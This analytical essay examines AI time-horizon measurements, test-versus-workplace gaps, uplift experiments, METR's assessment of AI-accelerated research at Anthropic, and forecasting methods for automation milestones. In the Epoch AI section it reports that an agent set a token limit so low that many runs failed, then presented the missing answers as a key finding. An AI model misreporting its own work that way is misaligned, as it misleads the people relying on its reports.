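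METR's formula can convert the published rates into such a horizon if we take the geometric midpoints of the two groups, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as the typical task lengths.

| Month | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Slope β | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 1.0 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 0.66 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

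The 50% horizon on real work grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for the test horizon, it would have grown nearly fourfold. The real-work horizon thus grew somewhat more slowly than the test horizon. Its growth may still have been exponential, but two data points are little evidence of that.

The 80% column is much less reliable because it extrapolates each curve from success rates on tasks of two hours or more down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would hardly have changed.

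The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. The Rundown AI notes that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which could explain some of the improvement.

### Are the test horizons 33 times too long?

Naam uses the OpenAI data, and similar data from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, to argue that forecasts based on test scores badly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam extrapolates horizons from test scores for models matched to the ones in the companies' data. At 80% success, these horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on September 1, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's.

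Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table above. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is similarly restrained, concluding that agents are automating some components of AI research but that people remain involved and there is no significant end-to-end acceleration.

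The numerators of Naam's ratios deserve more suspicion than the denominators. Naam reconstructed the numerators by converting ECI scores into horizons, rather than taking them from METR's tests. His *80%* horizon of 26.7 hours is almost the same as the longest *50%* horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured, which they published more than two months later. In METR's data, 80% horizons have been a tenth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours should therefore have an 80% horizon of roughly 3 to 7 hours, which is 13 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The 33-fold ratio is at the top of that range, and the 133-fold ratio is far above it. Stronger unreleased models could narrow the discrepancy.

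The two sides also measure task length differently. METR uses the time a newcomer takes, while OpenAI uses an AI classifier's estimate of how long "a human" would take. If the classifier had OpenAI's own researchers in mind, the same agent would get a much shorter horizon, because insiders work faster. At 50% success, where the data are better, the test horizon of 27 hours is about 12 times the implied real-work horizon of 2.2 hours. The difference between newcomers and insiders could account for that whole gap, though METR's comparison is too small to show that it does. Even if it does, the shorter figure would still be the useful one for OpenAI, because the agents save insiders' time.

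Researchers also choose what to delegate. They presumably keep many tasks they expect an agent to fail for themselves, which makes the internal horizon longer than it would be for all of their work. Correcting for this would widen Naam's gap. But researchers may also delegate vague or half-formed requests that METR would never put in a test, and some requests may be impossible for anyone.

Naam responds to critics on the last point, which strongly affects an 80% horizon. If a tenth of the requests in OpenAI's October data were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all requests. Refitting the curve gives an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes for all requests and 26 minutes for the possible ones. METR removes tasks it finds impossible, so the 26-minute figure is the fairer comparison.

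Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated one. In the table, the implied 80% horizon likewise rose by only about a quarter between March and October. Nearly all the progress was on longer tasks, which flattened the curve. But the same flattening appeared in METR's own tests, so much of the growing gap may reflect slow progress in reliability, both on tests and at work, rather than tests becoming less representative of real work.

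Reports of very long and very short horizons can both be accurate for the same year. In April 2026, METR reported early results from the MirrorCode benchmark, in which agents completed some coding tasks that take people weeks. That result describes the agents' best cases, while a 12-minute horizon is the length at which agents complete 80% of the tasks researchers give them.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

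Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work and judged them as it would judge an employee. The tasks included designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. The agents had to gather context and use tools as the staff do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best of six models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. An output that met every item would be good enough to automate the task.

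Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back if a person had submitted it. They also warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have met mostly the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models under test, so someone who accepted its report would have been worse off than with no report.

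The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that involved judgment or picking up a style from examples. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow when it designed a graphic, but it included so much information that the graphic was hard to read.

Epoch AI has since tested newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which have the highest ECI scores.

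No model has passed, partly because of how Epoch AI selects its tasks. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it removes tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing the remaining tasks however much work they take over. The number of tasks removed each year would be a better measure of automation than the average score.

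### People working with AI

Companies mostly use agents alongside people, so for now the more relevant question is how much faster those people work. In the first good experiment on this, which used data from February to June 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. The best measured horizon at the start of that period was about an hour. The developers knew their projects well, which fits the idea that the time a task takes a newcomer is a poor guide to how much time AI can save an expert.

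METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 but concluded that its data were unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that more and more developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI. Those who expected the largest gains were the most likely to refuse, so the measured speed-up was probably too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

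METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and asked them to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Each participant had eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

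Fable 5 was available by June 2026, at most about five months after Opus 4.6. METR's trend predicts one doubling of the horizon in that time, or slightly more. One pilot on one task can't show that a doubled horizon nearly doubles a worker's speed, especially since the goal was a single number that a program can measure, and optimising code is among the things recent models do best. The 1.8-fold speed-up means that the Fable 5 group reached a given result sooner. Their script wasn't necessarily 1.8 times as fast after eight hours, because further improvements may have been harder to find.

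### Why output doesn't double

Estimating a speed-up from a time horizon requires knowing how workers spend their time. Kwa lists prompting, waiting for the AI, checking its output and writing code by hand, and would like to use screen recordings or logs to measure the time spent on each for tasks of different lengths. A better model shortens some of these activities much more than others.

A hypothetical programmer works 40 hours a week. Twenty hours go on meetings, decisions and other work that can't be delegated. The other twenty go on ten two-hour tasks that an agent can attempt. Each attempt takes the programmer half an hour of prompting and checking, and if the agent fails, the programmer does the task by hand. The programmer loses no time waiting for the agent because there is other work to do. The agent starts with a two-hour horizon and has a slope of 0.6. Apart from the slope, these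 numbers are invented.

| Doublings | Horizon | Success on a two-hour task | Hours for the same week's work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 50% | 35.0 | 1.14× |
| 1 | 4 hours | 60% | 33.0 | 1.21× |
| 2 | 8 hours | 70% | 31.1 | 1.29× |
| 4 | 32 hours | 84% | 28.2 | 1.42× |
| 8 | 512 hours | 97% | 25.7 | 1.56× |

The first doubling saves the programmer two hours a week and raises output by about 6%. Eight doublings make the horizon 256 times as long and raise output by 36%. Even with a perfect agent, the programmer would still need 20 hours for the other work and five for prompting and checking. Output therefore cannot exceed 1.6 times the level without AI.

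Cutting the half hour of prompting and checking to 15 minutes would save 2.5 hours a week, more than the first doubling saves. Good automatic tests or clearer requests might do that without any change to the model.

A longer horizon also lets the programmer delegate bigger jobs, which saves prompting time. Suppose the ten tasks are parts of one 20-hour project that takes three hours to prompt and check as a single job. With a 32-hour horizon, the agent has a 57% chance of completing it. The programmer would spend 11.6 hours on average, against 8.2 hours when delegating the parts separately, because after a failure they would have to redo the whole project. The single job starts to take slightly less time only at a horizon of about 500 hours. In practice people would repair a failed project instead of starting again, but Kwa expects better agents' failures to be more complex and each to take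 more labour.

As the agent improves, the 20 hours of other work take up a larger share of the week, rising from half of the original week to nearly 80% in the last row. OpenAI's September report says that in research, too, the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. A doubling could have a larger effect if it allowed agents to take over some of those 20 hours of work, which the table assumes they never do.

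Agent activity does not measure output. OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday in mid-August and 5.7 per researcher in October, but the research organisation was clearly not producing nearly seven times as much as its people could alone. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth ten without, a 1.7-fold gain.

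People also change what they do when they have AI, which complicates any such figure. Some developers told METR (2026) that they had begun to pick tasks that suited agents. In a May note on task substitution, METR separates the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the change in the value of the work.

The three can differ a lot. Suppose an analyst used to spend 36 hours a week on research and four hours making four charts, and AI now makes charts ten times faster. The old workload would now take 36.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.1. If the analyst instead keeps spending four hours on charts and makes 40 of them, the new workload would have taken 76 hours without AI, a speed-up of 1.9. But if each of the 36 extra charts is worth only as much as six minutes of research, the value of the week's work rises by just 9%.

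When METR surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt gains that large. The developers in its 2025 experiment had believed that AI made them about 20% faster.

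## How far can the trend be extended into the future?

Extending the trend takes one line of arithmetic. Kinniment and colleagues found a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026. If it doubles every D months, it reaches a length of H hours after

D × log₂(H/27)

months. A work month is about 167 hours and a work year about 2,000.

| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
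|---|---|---|---|
| Work month | 2.6 | 9 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| Work year | 6.2 | 22 months (late 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

The 80% horizon would reach that point later. At the faster pace, the delay would be about a year if success curves keep the shape they had for Claude Opus 4.6.

These dates are a forecast only if the causes of past growth continue at the same pace and each further doubling is no harder than the last. Neither condition is guaranteed, and the causes are disputed.

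### What has kept the horizon doubling

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, has grown exponentially because companies keep buying more chips. Larger training runs alone can't explain the trend in task horizons, but more chips also allow more experiments and new kinds of training. According to a February 2026 commentary on METR's data, the build-up will last only a few more years, because continuing it past 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

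Reinforcement learning better explains the faster pace since 2024, but part of that boost may be temporary. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount nearly a hundredfold without buying more chips, but only once. After that, the compute it uses for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than its total compute.

This training also takes more compute on longer tasks, because the reward arrives only when the attempt is over. The UK AI Security Institute found that token use grows with the time a human needs for the task, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. At that rate, an attempt at a work-month task uses 36 to 167 times as many tokens as an attempt at a one-hour task, and may produce only one pass-or-fail result. The problem would be smaller if skills learned on day-long tasks carried over to month-long ones, or if developers found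 good ways to reward partial progress.

Developers have also let models use more computation on each task. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, a 20-fold larger token budget lengthened the 80% horizon sevenfold. At that rate, extending the horizon from 27 hours to a work year through larger budgets alone would take about 750 times as many tokens per task. Cheaper tokens would help, but larger budgets seem likely to add only a few doublings.

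Nobody has worked out how much each of these changes contributed. When Epoch AI compared eight curves, the best fit on three of its four measures was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But heavier reinforcement learning, larger budgets and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so we can't tell from the curve which of them mattered most or which will stop producing gains first.

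Some forecasters expect the doubling time to shorten, mainly because they expect AI to speed up AI research. This effect could grow over time, because each improved model helps to build the next.

### Why the doublings might get closer together

Another argument for faster growth is purely logical. An AI that could do anything a skilled person can do, however long it takes, would have an infinite horizon, because there would be no task length at which it failed half the time. A quantity that doubles at fixed intervals never becomes infinite, so if such an AI is ever built, the doublings must speed up beforehand. Kwa calls this a good argument in METR's January note.

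Even if the curve eventually bends upward, the horizon could first double ten more times at a steady rate, or a lack of compute could slow growth before then. Human-level ability also wouldn't automatically make the horizon infinite. An AI that exactly matched METR's human baseliners, including their lapses from boredom, would have had a horizon of about an hour and a half.

The dates depend heavily on how sharply the curve bends. Suppose each doubling takes d times as long as the one before it, and the next one takes D months. Then n doublings take

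D × (1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

months. Below, D is 3.6 months and the horizon again starts at 27 hours.

| Each doubling takes | Work month | Work year | 100 work years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last (d = 0.9) | 9 months | 17 months | 27 months | 36 months |
| The same time (d = 1) | 9 months | 22 months | 46 months | Never |
| 10% more time than the last (d = 1.1) | 10 months | 29 months | 87 months | Never |

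The three rows barely differ for the first few doublings, so a forecaster could see the horizon reach a work month and still not know which row is right. At a horizon of 100 work years, the first and last rows are five years apart.

Several curves fit the past data about equally well, so the data offer little help in deciding how far the trend can be extended. Epoch AI tested predictions mainly six months ahead, and at most a year ahead. A curve that predicts well six months ahead could still be badly wrong about when the horizon will reach a work-year, which is nearly two years away even at the fast rate.

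### How one parameter moved a forecast by 22 years

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, built this uncertainty into its model of AI progress. In that scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027. The model forecasts several milestones, including the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

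The first version of the model estimated when an AI would have a long enough time horizon to be an Automated Coder. Its Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor corresponds to d in the formula above, but applies to effective compute (training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) instead of calendar time. It describes how much more progress each doubling needs than the one before. According to Kwa, this parameter alone can move the predicted date of the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data to set it.

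The assumed change in doubling time has so much influence because the target is many doublings away. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. That model had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which is 10.7 doublings short of a work year. Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at four months. If that stayed constant, the target date would be September 2029. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the date would be May 2028. If each took 10% more, it would be early 2032, and at 20% more it would be 2036. A slowdown in compute growth would push the later dates back further.

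Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, more than a year earlier than steady doubling would give. Anyone who cites that date as an extrapolation of METR's trend is therefore also assuming that progress will speed up.

By August the group had become dissatisfied with the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that disagreement over how fast the trend should bend is a huge weakness, as is the difficulty of saying what horizon an Automated Coder needs. An Automated Coder may not correspond to any finite horizon.

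Their preferred replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume uplift minus one grows exponentially, subtracting one because an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The target is much nearer, so it matters less whether growth stays exponential. But the inputs come partly from employees' reports of their own productivity, which people often overestimate.

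Three methods, based on horizons, uplift and company revenue, gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Their overall medians for the Automated Coder still ranged from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland), and Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most important new evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

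One estimate is that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had become about twice as fast, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The result also depends on models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz notes that the public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace.

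METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably helped start it in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. But Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, and that researchers reported only "signs of life". So the speed-up comes mainly from people working with AI.

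Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing it might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

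*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding matters more for extending the horizon trend than the doubled pace itself, but it is especially hard to judge because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

METR took no payment except free tokens, which it used mostly for the analysis. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

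### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling research labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The argument starts from effective compute, which grows through larger training runs and better algorithms. Let c be the yearly growth from training compute and m the yearly growth from algorithms, both measured in doublings. Total yearly progress is c + m. To double it while c stays the same, m has to rise to c + 2m, which is 2 + c/m times its old value. If the two contributed equally before, algorithms must improve three times as fast. If compute contributed half as much as algorithms, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about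 the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Improving algorithms requires both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of labour when compute is fixed. Making improvement two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times as much because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. This would be equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

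Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. I'd be cautious about this agreement, because the developers in METR's 2025 experiment badly misjudged their own speed. Other evidence suggests a large effect but doesn't establish its size. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions and if code quality is unchanged, the same figure implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

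Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that only labour increased. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is a different thing. Tadepalli uses the formula

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

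If labour and compute both grow by the same factor, progress speeds up by that factor too. Making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would then take 2.5 times as much of each, compared with 5.3 times as much labour if compute stayed fixed. AI's share of the acceleration would drop below 50%. Tadepalli's argument depends on what Anthropic had reason to do, so figures for Anthropic's research compute could strengthen or refute it.

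### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer but is less sure about what would follow. An intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence, requires a feedback loop that stays strong even if compute stops growing. Better models must supply more research labour, that labour must add to total research effort, and the added effort must produce better models.

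Davidson finds the first link, from capability to labour, much stronger than expected, since a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour. The evidence on the second link, from labour to progress, is weaker. Progress doubled without hitting a compute bottleneck, which rules out the strictest claims that labour is useless without more chips, but a bottleneck could still appear later. Tadepalli's objection matters most for this second link. If Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute, the past year hardly tested whether labour alone can keep speeding up progress.

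Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. If horizon growth sped up in proportion, the doubling time would fall from 3.6 months to between 1.2 and 1.8 months, and the 6.2 doublings from 27 hours to a work year would take 7 to 11 months. That period would begin at full automation, which has not happened.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts the most. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Crediting AI with 80% of one doubling gives this figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. Barring a deliberate slowdown, all of the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

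Simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues put this milestone between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulated runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The forecast is later if those runs must also have a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May. I would give the February date little weight, because it relies on rare runs of a model that had just failed a test. Even in Kokotajlo's version, which is the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of runs had reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues don't yet know why the model failed.

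### How earlier forecasts have done

| Forecast | Prediction | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | Work-month horizon in about 2030 | On course for September 2027 to mid-2028 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 (median) | 27 hours |
| February 2026 commentary | Return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026 or in 2027 | Doubling time of 3.6 months |
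| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | 27 hours |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold AI-driven speed-up by November | About 1.7-fold, if METR is right |

The 2025 paper's forecast extended the long-run trend unchanged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, and doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 8 hours by November 2026. METR found 27 hours, nearly two doublings more. Even if growth now slowed to the seven-month pace, the horizon would reach one work-month well before 2030.

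Forecasts of a sudden leap have not done well either. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt looked back on arguments that had seemed fairly compelling for very fast progress that year. On those arguments, much more reinforcement learning might have produced an 8-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5 had just come out with a horizon of a little over two hours. Cotra raised her forecast in March 2026 because of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Her revised forecast now looks about two doublings too high, though the change of task suite makes the size of the miss uncertain. The Opus estimate was noisy and near the limit of the test, so it was a poor reason to abandon the earlier forecast, which has held up well.

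The predicted slowdown hasn't shown up, but the commentary allowed until the end of 2027 for a full return to the old pace, so it could still prove right. The commentary also guessed that AI would double the pace of research and development at AI companies once horizons reached about six months, in early 2028, but this now looks wrong. METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress had already doubled when the best public models had a horizon of 27 hours. Six months of work is about 1,000 hours, or 37 times as long. Anthropic's internal models are stronger than its public ones, but it seems very unlikely that their horizons are 37 times as long.

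Forecasters had generally predicted the time horizon better than AI's effect on research. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that progress was 70 to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. In November, they put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons use different measures, and most of the apparent reversal comes from METR's assessment, much of which outsiders cannot verify.

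Kwa has also published a simpler version of the AI Futures model with eight parameters. The February 2026 summary in METR's *Notes* gives the model's prediction as 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. This forecast would also have to change substantially if METR's reading of Anthropic is correct.

### What would a one-year horizon mean?

Most work that takes months involves colleagues, managers and customers, but METR's tasks don't. Kwa therefore warns that reasonable people could extend the task suite to months or years in different ways and get quite different trends. Extrapolating the current trend gives a date for a 2,000-hour horizon, but doesn't specify which 2,000-hour tasks that horizon refers to.

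Cotra doubts that there are many long tasks that can't be divided into shorter ones. A month-long project is easier to divide than an hour of debugging, and projects that take years of labour almost always consist of smaller pieces done by different people. A mathematician who spends a year on one hard conjecture may be doing a true year-long task, but most large software projects look more like many tasks of a few weeks each.

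If large projects can be split into smaller tasks, agents that could handle 80-hour tasks might be able to take on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the work. The time horizon measured in solo time, the time one person would need, would then rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. Cotra's colleague Tom proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need instead. Team time and solo time are nearly the same for tasks of up to about 20 hours, but they could diverge quickly for longer tasks, so a steady rise in team time might appear as faster-than-exponential growth in solo time.

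Agents still have to be reliable when a long project is split into shorter tasks. A 2,000-hour project contains twenty-five 80-hour pieces, and agents need a 97.3% success rate on each to have an even chance of getting them all right at the first attempt. Under a constant hazard rate, that success rate implies a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours. Splitting helps only if the agents can catch failed pieces and redo them before the rest of the project depends on them.

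Cotra also thinks that dividing a six-month project into parts that workers can complete without understanding the whole might itself be a two-month task. Agents are cheap to run and don't tire of tedious work, so they can keep far more detailed records than human teams do, which could make up for some of the lost context. Cotra expects splitting to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, but probably not for everything.

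To measure a horizon of one work-year directly, METR would have to time people on tasks of that length. Timing four people on a single such task would take 8,000 hours of skilled labour, over three times the total for all the baselines in its 2025 study. It would also take a year, during which a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would grow tenfold.

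## How should a forecaster turn the curve into a capability claim?

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months. No one could prove this false, because it omits what AI is getting better at and how the improvement is measured. A testable claim has to specify the kind of task, whose completion time sets the task's length, the success rate, who judges success, and the date.

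### From a horizon to a date

Each adjustment to a horizon multiplies or divides it by some factor. On a curve that doubles at a steady rate, each factor is worth a number of doublings, and the doublings add up. Suppose the target is a task of H hours and the measured 50% horizon is T₀. Let r be the horizon at the required success rate as a fraction of the 50% horizon, and let g be how many times shorter horizons are on the work in question than on the test. The number of doublings still needed is

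N = log₂(H/T₀) + log₂(1/r) + log₂(g)

and at D months per doubling, the target date is D × N months after the starting measurement. The middle term is the reliability lag, measured in doublings.

A forecaster can then go through these steps:

1. Write the claim out in full, with all five details.
2. Take a measured horizon for the nearest kind of task, with its confidence interval.
3. Convert it to the required success rate, using at least two values of r, because nobody knows the exact shape of the success curve.
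4. Adjust for the domain and for the difference between test tasks and real work. If anyone has measured the adjusted quantity directly, compare the two.
5. Apply a range of doubling times that includes the recent rate and the long-run one.
6. Name an observation, due well before the target date, that would show the forecast to be wrong.

The target should also be close to the horizons people have already measured, because METR warns about extending the task suite to months or years. A 40-hour target is only one and a half times the longest published horizon, so it largely avoids that problem.

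### A worked forecast: 40-hour tasks inside a company

When will public agents finish 40-hour software tasks inside a company, unaided, at 80% success?

Here the 40 hours are the working time of a skilled newcomer, as in METR's tests. If they were an insider's hours, reaching the target would take another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, based on METR's small comparison of maintainers and contractors. "Unaided" means that nobody intervenes between the request and the delivery. The work succeeds if whoever normally reviews such work at the company accepts it as delivered.

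In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) ask when companies will build software with agents instead of buying it. They recommend setting the acceptance standard before the agent starts. This matters for forecasts too, because a reviewer who sets the standard after seeing the result can make almost any forecast come true.

The starting level is the 50% horizon of 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026. Reaching 40 hours at 50% success takes 0.6 doublings. Under a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon is about 0.32 of the 50% horizon, so today's 80% horizon on test tasks would be 8.6 hours, which is 2.2 doublings short of 40. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 0.10, which would make the 80% horizon 2.7 hours and leave 3.9 doublings. If real work shortens horizons 33-fold, as Naam argues from a disputed comparison with OpenAI's internal data,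 reaching 40 hours takes another five doublings.

| 80% horizon as a fraction of the 50% horizon | Months per doubling | Test tasks | Real work, with a 33-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 3.6 | July 2027 | January 2029 |
| 0.32 | 7 | March 2028 | February 2031 |
| 0.10 | 3.6 | January 2028 | July 2029 |
| 0.10 | 7 | February 2029 | February 2032 |

These dates count from METR's report of November 20. Counting from the release of the model it tested would make them all slightly earlier.

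Starting from the earliest date, July 2027, adding the real-work gap causes the largest delay, 18 months. Switching to the slower doubling time adds between seven and eight months, and switching to the lower reliability ratio adds six. But the doubling time matters more when more doublings remain. With the gap and the lower ratio already included, the slower doubling time adds 30 months.

An error in the starting level matters less. Even ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for systematic error in the human times amounts to only 1.2 doublings, which take about four months at the fast pace and eight months at the slow pace.

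### Don't multiply the worst cases

The February 2032 date uses the most pessimistic value of every input in the table, and the workplace data contradict that combination. Multiplying a 27-hour horizon by the ratio of 0.10 and dividing by the gap of 33 gives an 80% horizon of five minutes on real work, but OpenAI's October data imply about 12 to 16 minutes. A ratio of 0.32 with the same gap gives 16 minutes, so using the lower ratio with the full gap probably counts some of the same unreliability twice.

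It is easier to estimate today's 80% horizon on the company's work directly. It could be about 5 hours if the test result carries over fully, or 14 minutes if the work is like what OpenAI's researchers delegate. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 65 minutes. A reasonable range for the doubling time is 3.6 months, the recent rate, to 7 months, the long-run rate. Five months is a reasonable middle value because the 50% horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks doubled at roughly that rate between March and October.

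A forecaster can then give the middle value of each input a probability of 50% and the outer values 25% each. These weights are judgments, and a forecaster who knows the company should change them. If the two inputs are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the chance of each combination.

| 80% horizon today | Doublings to 40 hours | 3.6 months each | 5 months each | 7 months each |
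|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 3.0 | October 2027 (6%) | February 2028 (13%) | August 2028 (6%) |
| 65 minutes | 5.2 | June 2028 (13%) | January 2029 (25%) | December 2029 (13%) |
| 14 minutes | 7.4 | February 2029 (6%) | December 2029 (13%) | March 2031 (6%) |

The median date is January 2029. The chance of success is about 6% by the end of 2027 and about 38% by the end of 2028. The latest date has a one in sixteen chance, so it no longer dominates the forecast.

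The doubling time and the starting level may not be independent. If training on automatically scored tasks has made test horizons grow unusually fast, rapid growth would tend to occur alongside a wide gap between horizons on tests and on real work. In the extreme case, where the shortest doubling time always comes with the 14-minute starting level and the longest with the 5-hour one, the dates would run from August 2028 to February 2029. The opposite pairing would stretch them from October 2027 to March 2031.

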